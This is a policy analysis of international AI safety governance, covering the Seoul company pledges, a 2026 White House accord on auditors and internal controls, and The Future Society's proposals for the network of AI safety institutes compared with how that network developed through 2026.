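How far the signatories have kept their pledges is only partly clear. The pledge to publish a safety framework is the easiest for outsiders to check. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and both companies have since updated them, as the Seoul text allows. But both published their first versions in 2023, before the summit, so the frameworks are weak evidence that the pledges changed what these companies did.

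The promise to withhold a dangerous model is much harder to check. To judge all 20 signatories fairly, an outsider would need to know which models each company had built, how it had tested them and why it had held any back, and most of that evidence stays inside the companies. A company with lenient thresholds could also keep the promise without ever withholding a model. In December 2025 the experts in London were still proposing that regulators measure adherence, which suggests that few regulators were doing so.

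The latest voluntary scheme adds outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Four of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were among the original Seoul signatories. The other two are Nvidia and SpaceX.

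The accord set no deadlines at first. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

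An external auditor could check some of the steps that companies judge for themselves under the Seoul pledges. But each company hires its own auditor, whereas the London proposal would have governments license the examiners and set the standard. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also say only that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

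## The network of AI safety institutes

The Future Society's (TFS) most detailed work on a summit result is *Weaving a Safety Net*, its November 2024 report on the AISI Network. TFS summarised the report in the article *Safer together*, published on 18 November, two days before the Network's first meeting opened in San Francisco. Frank Ryan, an associate at TFS, and George Gor, an analyst there, co-wrote the article, according to their OECD profiles. Ryan also belonged to a US AI Safety Institute task force on generative AI, so he probably had first-hand knowledge of one of the member institutes.

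For the report, TFS reviewed governments' commitments and the ways institutes already cooperated. There was little experience to review because most institutes were only months old and, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), had so far cooperated in pairs, as Britain and the United States had agreed to do in April 2024. TFS could therefore only predict the benefits of a wider network.

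### Four expected benefits

TFS thought institutes would learn faster if they shared methods and results through joint tests, workshops and staff exchanges. It also expected cooperation to help them respond faster to incidents. A security breach in an AI system with users around the world could harm many countries at once, and institutes that had already agreed how to share data and whom to call would lose less time.

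Specialisation would save money and staff. CSIS found that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 employees and mostly had annual budgets of around $10 million, though Britain's was about $65 million. Institutes this small can hardly cover every risk. TFS suggested that some might concentrate on incidents and others on technical evaluations, so that they would compete less for the same experts. CSIS thought it too early to assign such roles, since some members had not said whether they would set up an institute.

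TFS also warned that institutes could come to rely on each other too much. A political shift or a diplomatic dispute could end the cooperation, which would be very damaging in a critical area of safety. Suppose only one institute can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If its government withdraws, the other nine members lose that ability and may need years to rebuild it. Two or three institutes could maintain the same skill as a backup, but this would reduce the savings. TFS did not say how much overlap it wanted.

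Its fourth benefit was mutual recognition, under which members accept one another's test results. A developer could then avoid repeating similar tests in every country. On trade, CSIS similarly argued that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive.

### Accepting a test from another country

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent to handle bank customers' requests and wants to offer it in Singapore and Japan. Singapore's institute gives the agent 200 tasks in English and uses a language model to grade the results. The grader passes the agent on 150 tasks, or 75%. Japan's institute will accept any agent that passes 70%, so it appears not to need its own test.

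The result depends heavily on the grader. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two language models used as graders in the Network's third joint test disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were more lenient than the humans for most languages. At the lower rate, Singapore's grader would disagree with a human on 46 of the 200 tasks. If it passed 36 that a human would have failed and failed 10 that a human would have passed, human graders would have passed the agent on only 124 tasks, or 62%, which is below Japan's limit.

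The two institutes would therefore have to settle who grades the test, and several other matters, before either could safely rely on the other's result:

- **Language:** The agent may be less safe in Japanese. In the joint test, safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, but not for every model and risk.
- **Refusals:** In the joint test, as described by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, an agent failed if it refused a harmless task. An institute that cared only about leaks might pass it, since an agent that does nothing leaks nothing.
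- **Settings:** One model in the cybersecurity tests became less accurate as testers raised its "temperature", which controls how random its output is, while another hardly changed.
- **Updates:** The developer may alter the agent after the test, so the institutes need a rule for when a result expires.
- **Evidence:** Japan would want to check the records of the test, but the developer may have given access only to Singapore.

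The last of these may be the hardest to settle. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if it would pass the results on. Governments might also hold back results relevant to national security, such as how well a model assists with cyberattacks.

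Japan's acceptance would also have limited legal force. TFS wrote of a tested model gaining credibility across the Network, but that would not give its developer the right to sell it. Most members are not regulators, but the EU's AI Office is, and it would have to decide whether a foreign test could count towards a developer's duties under the AI Act.

### Who would run the Network

TFS thought the Network needed a secretariat, a standing office to coordinate its members' work. The secretariat's tasks would include aligning research agendas, standardising evaluations, managing admissions and securing funds. In late 2024 the British and American institutes were doing much of the organising informally, according to Adan and colleagues.

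TFS compared three models:

| Secretariat | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates among members, as in the G7 | Members share the work and the influence, and each host brings its own expertise | Priorities shift with the host, and frequent handovers lose knowledge and slow long-term projects |
| Stays in one country, like the World Bank | Steady leadership, long-term planning, existing offices and contacts | The host may dominate, or seem to, which could deter other regions from taking a full part |
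| Sits inside the UN or the OECD | Credibility, links to countries without institutes, legal immunity, and funding that could reflect each member's GDP | Slow procedures, less attention to frontier risks, and more difficulty for companies that want to share models |

It left the choice to the members and asked them to use the San Francisco meeting to define the Network's scope, set terms for membership and agree on concrete projects. This was a sensible order of work for a body that had never met, but it gave delegates little help with the choice.

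Other organisations took firmer positions on how the Network should be led. CSIS, whose paper Microsoft funded, warned that rotating leadership can be ineffective and favour whichever country is in charge. It wanted members' influence to depend on how much money, staff and expertise they contributed, which would probably put the United States and Britain in the lead. Adan and colleagues proposed permanent places for those two countries and one to three rotating places for other members. That would reduce the loss of knowledge at each handover, but the two countries could still seem to dominate. Adan and colleagues also credited TFS with the idea of a secretariat inside the UN or OECD, and thought it might be worth exploring once the Network was more established.

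The Future of Life Institute had made the simplest proposal six months earlier, on the day before the Seoul summit. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) asked the AI safety institutes to formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. A coordinator needs no treaty and little money. Bello also saw this as a step towards an international agency on AI, which the Future of Life Institute had proposed before Bletchley.

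### Partners, rivals and companies

TFS advised the Network to be selective in its work with the UN. The institutes could supply technical knowledge about advanced AI to UN bodies such as the planned scientific panel, but they should protect their independence and specialist focus. TFS also asked the UN to balance the institutes' advice with contributions from other states, so that countries without an institute would still have a say.

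It suggested that the institutes and the OECD work together more closely. They could collaborate on the international scientific report, produce yearly risk assessments, track AI incidents and monitor how companies follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The institutes might be useful to such bodies. As CSIS noted, the code tells developers to identify and reduce risks but gives little guidance on how, and the institutes had the technical staff to work that out.

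TFS also wanted contact with countries outside the Network through the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation. Countries that could not afford their own institute might share a regional one, as EU members in effect do through the AI Office. However, TFS did not explain what rights any of these partners would have.

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership to fill this gap. Core members would vote and have access to all shared resources, associates would join working groups without a vote, and observers would contribute to particular projects. The tiers offered a way to include China, which develops some of the most advanced models but which the United States was reluctant to admit. China could become an associate, or individual Chinese bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab could become observers. The Network could then discuss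 common dangers with Chinese researchers without showing them its most sensitive work. CSIS preferred to require new members to show enough expertise to contribute. This would keep the group effective but exclude many of the countries TFS hoped to reach, and CSIS suggested separate partnership programmes for them.

TFS proposed giving civil society a place within the Network to represent the public interest and hold the Network to account. It also advised members to use companies' expertise and access to models while guarding against industry capture, but it did not say how. Adan and colleagues were again more specific, proposing to admit companies only as observers, exclude them from some discussions, such as those on the Network's priorities, and perhaps require them to honour their Seoul pledges first. They also advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, because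 the information is so sensitive. This is sound security advice, but it makes mutual recognition harder, because most members would have to trust tests they could not repeat before a model's release.

### A structure for the summits

The summits had no secretariat either. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo from January 2025, proposed a more formal structure for them. Its 30 authors included Bello, Adan, Guest and TFS co-founder Nicolas Miailhe. The memo lists Miailhe's affiliation as his start-up, PRISM Eval, but the author notes also describe him as chairman of TFS's board. The memo is not a TFS statement, and it states that not every author agreed with every recommendation.

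The memo recommended yearly summits with smaller meetings in between, and a semi-permanent core team that would work alongside each host. Past, present and future hosts would plan the agenda together. One track of each summit would deal with the governance of advanced AI and involve a core group of countries, potentially including both China and the United States. A second track, open to more countries, would cover AI's benefits to the public.

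This resembles the mixed secretariat that Adan and colleagues had proposed for the Network, and it is a reasonable answer to the problem TFS had identified with rotation. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* also raises a difficulty that TFS had overlooked. TFS treated the UN and the OECD as a single option and described both as inclusive, but China does not belong to the OECD and might trust the process less if the secretariat were there.

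The summits have not adopted the memo's main reforms. A follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), found that the series had announced hosts up to 2028 but still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and let hosts set the agenda. Miailhe was not an author this time.

### The Network's first two years

The nine founding countries and the EU planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, according to the mission statement from the San Francisco meeting, available from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. They qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They also hoped to develop shared ways of interpreting test results, which mutual recognition would require. The statement does not mention a secretariat or a plan for responding to incidents. The United States became the first chair, according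 to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Delegates also pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

Joint testing soon became the Network's main activity. Members ran a first exercise in November 2024 and a second, on evaluating models in different languages, in February 2025. They published the third in July 2025, when their directors met in Vancouver. Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led tests of agents' cybersecurity skills. Kenya and France wrote new tasks, and several other members translated the material and graded the results. Singapore's part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages.

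The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, whereas an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations produced rates of up to about 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The institutes were mainly interested in the testing methods, and found many problems with them. In the cybersecurity tests, for example, faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have understated what the agents could do.

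The institutes' priorities were changing. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and away from bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI now takes part in the Network partly to promote American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

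At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the Network's two founding institutes had already dropped from theirs.

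TFS had warned about political shifts like these, but they did not end the cooperation. The United States is not listed as a participant in the third joint test, but it sent a representative to Vancouver, according to Australia's Department of Industry, and hosted the San Diego meeting.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement on how to evaluate AI. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should state their objectives, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not agreed on how much information evaluators should share. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best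 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network still had its original ten members and planned to work on guidance for testing agents next.

China remained outside the network, and that summer it was trying to build an alternative structure for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### How TFS's advice compares with events

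| TFS's advice in November 2024 | The Network by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share knowledge through joint tests and workshops | Three large joint tests, technical workshops and a guidance document |
| Prepare a joint response to incidents | No public sign of one |
| Let institutes specialise, without relying on each other too much | Members divide the work within projects but have no fixed specialities |
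| Recognise one another's evaluations | Common methods, but apparently no agreement to accept results |
| Create a secretariat | Britain acts as coordinator, which is closest to TFS's single-country model, though the role may not be permanent |
| Involve other coalitions and regional bodies | The same ten members |
| Give civil society a place | Civil society groups attended the 2026 Seoul meeting, but have no known formal role |
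| Guard against industry capture | Companies attend meetings, and the Network has published no clear rules on their influence |

The Network's work matches TFS's proposals most closely on shared knowledge, but this is poor evidence of TFS's influence. The Network presented its first joint test in San Francisco within days of TFS's article, so the members must have planned it earlier, and in Seoul governments had already listed shared evaluations as a possible project. Britain's appointment as coordinator matches Bello's proposal at least as well as TFS's. Adan and colleagues did credit TFS with the idea of a secretariat inside the UN or OECD, but the Network has not adopted it.
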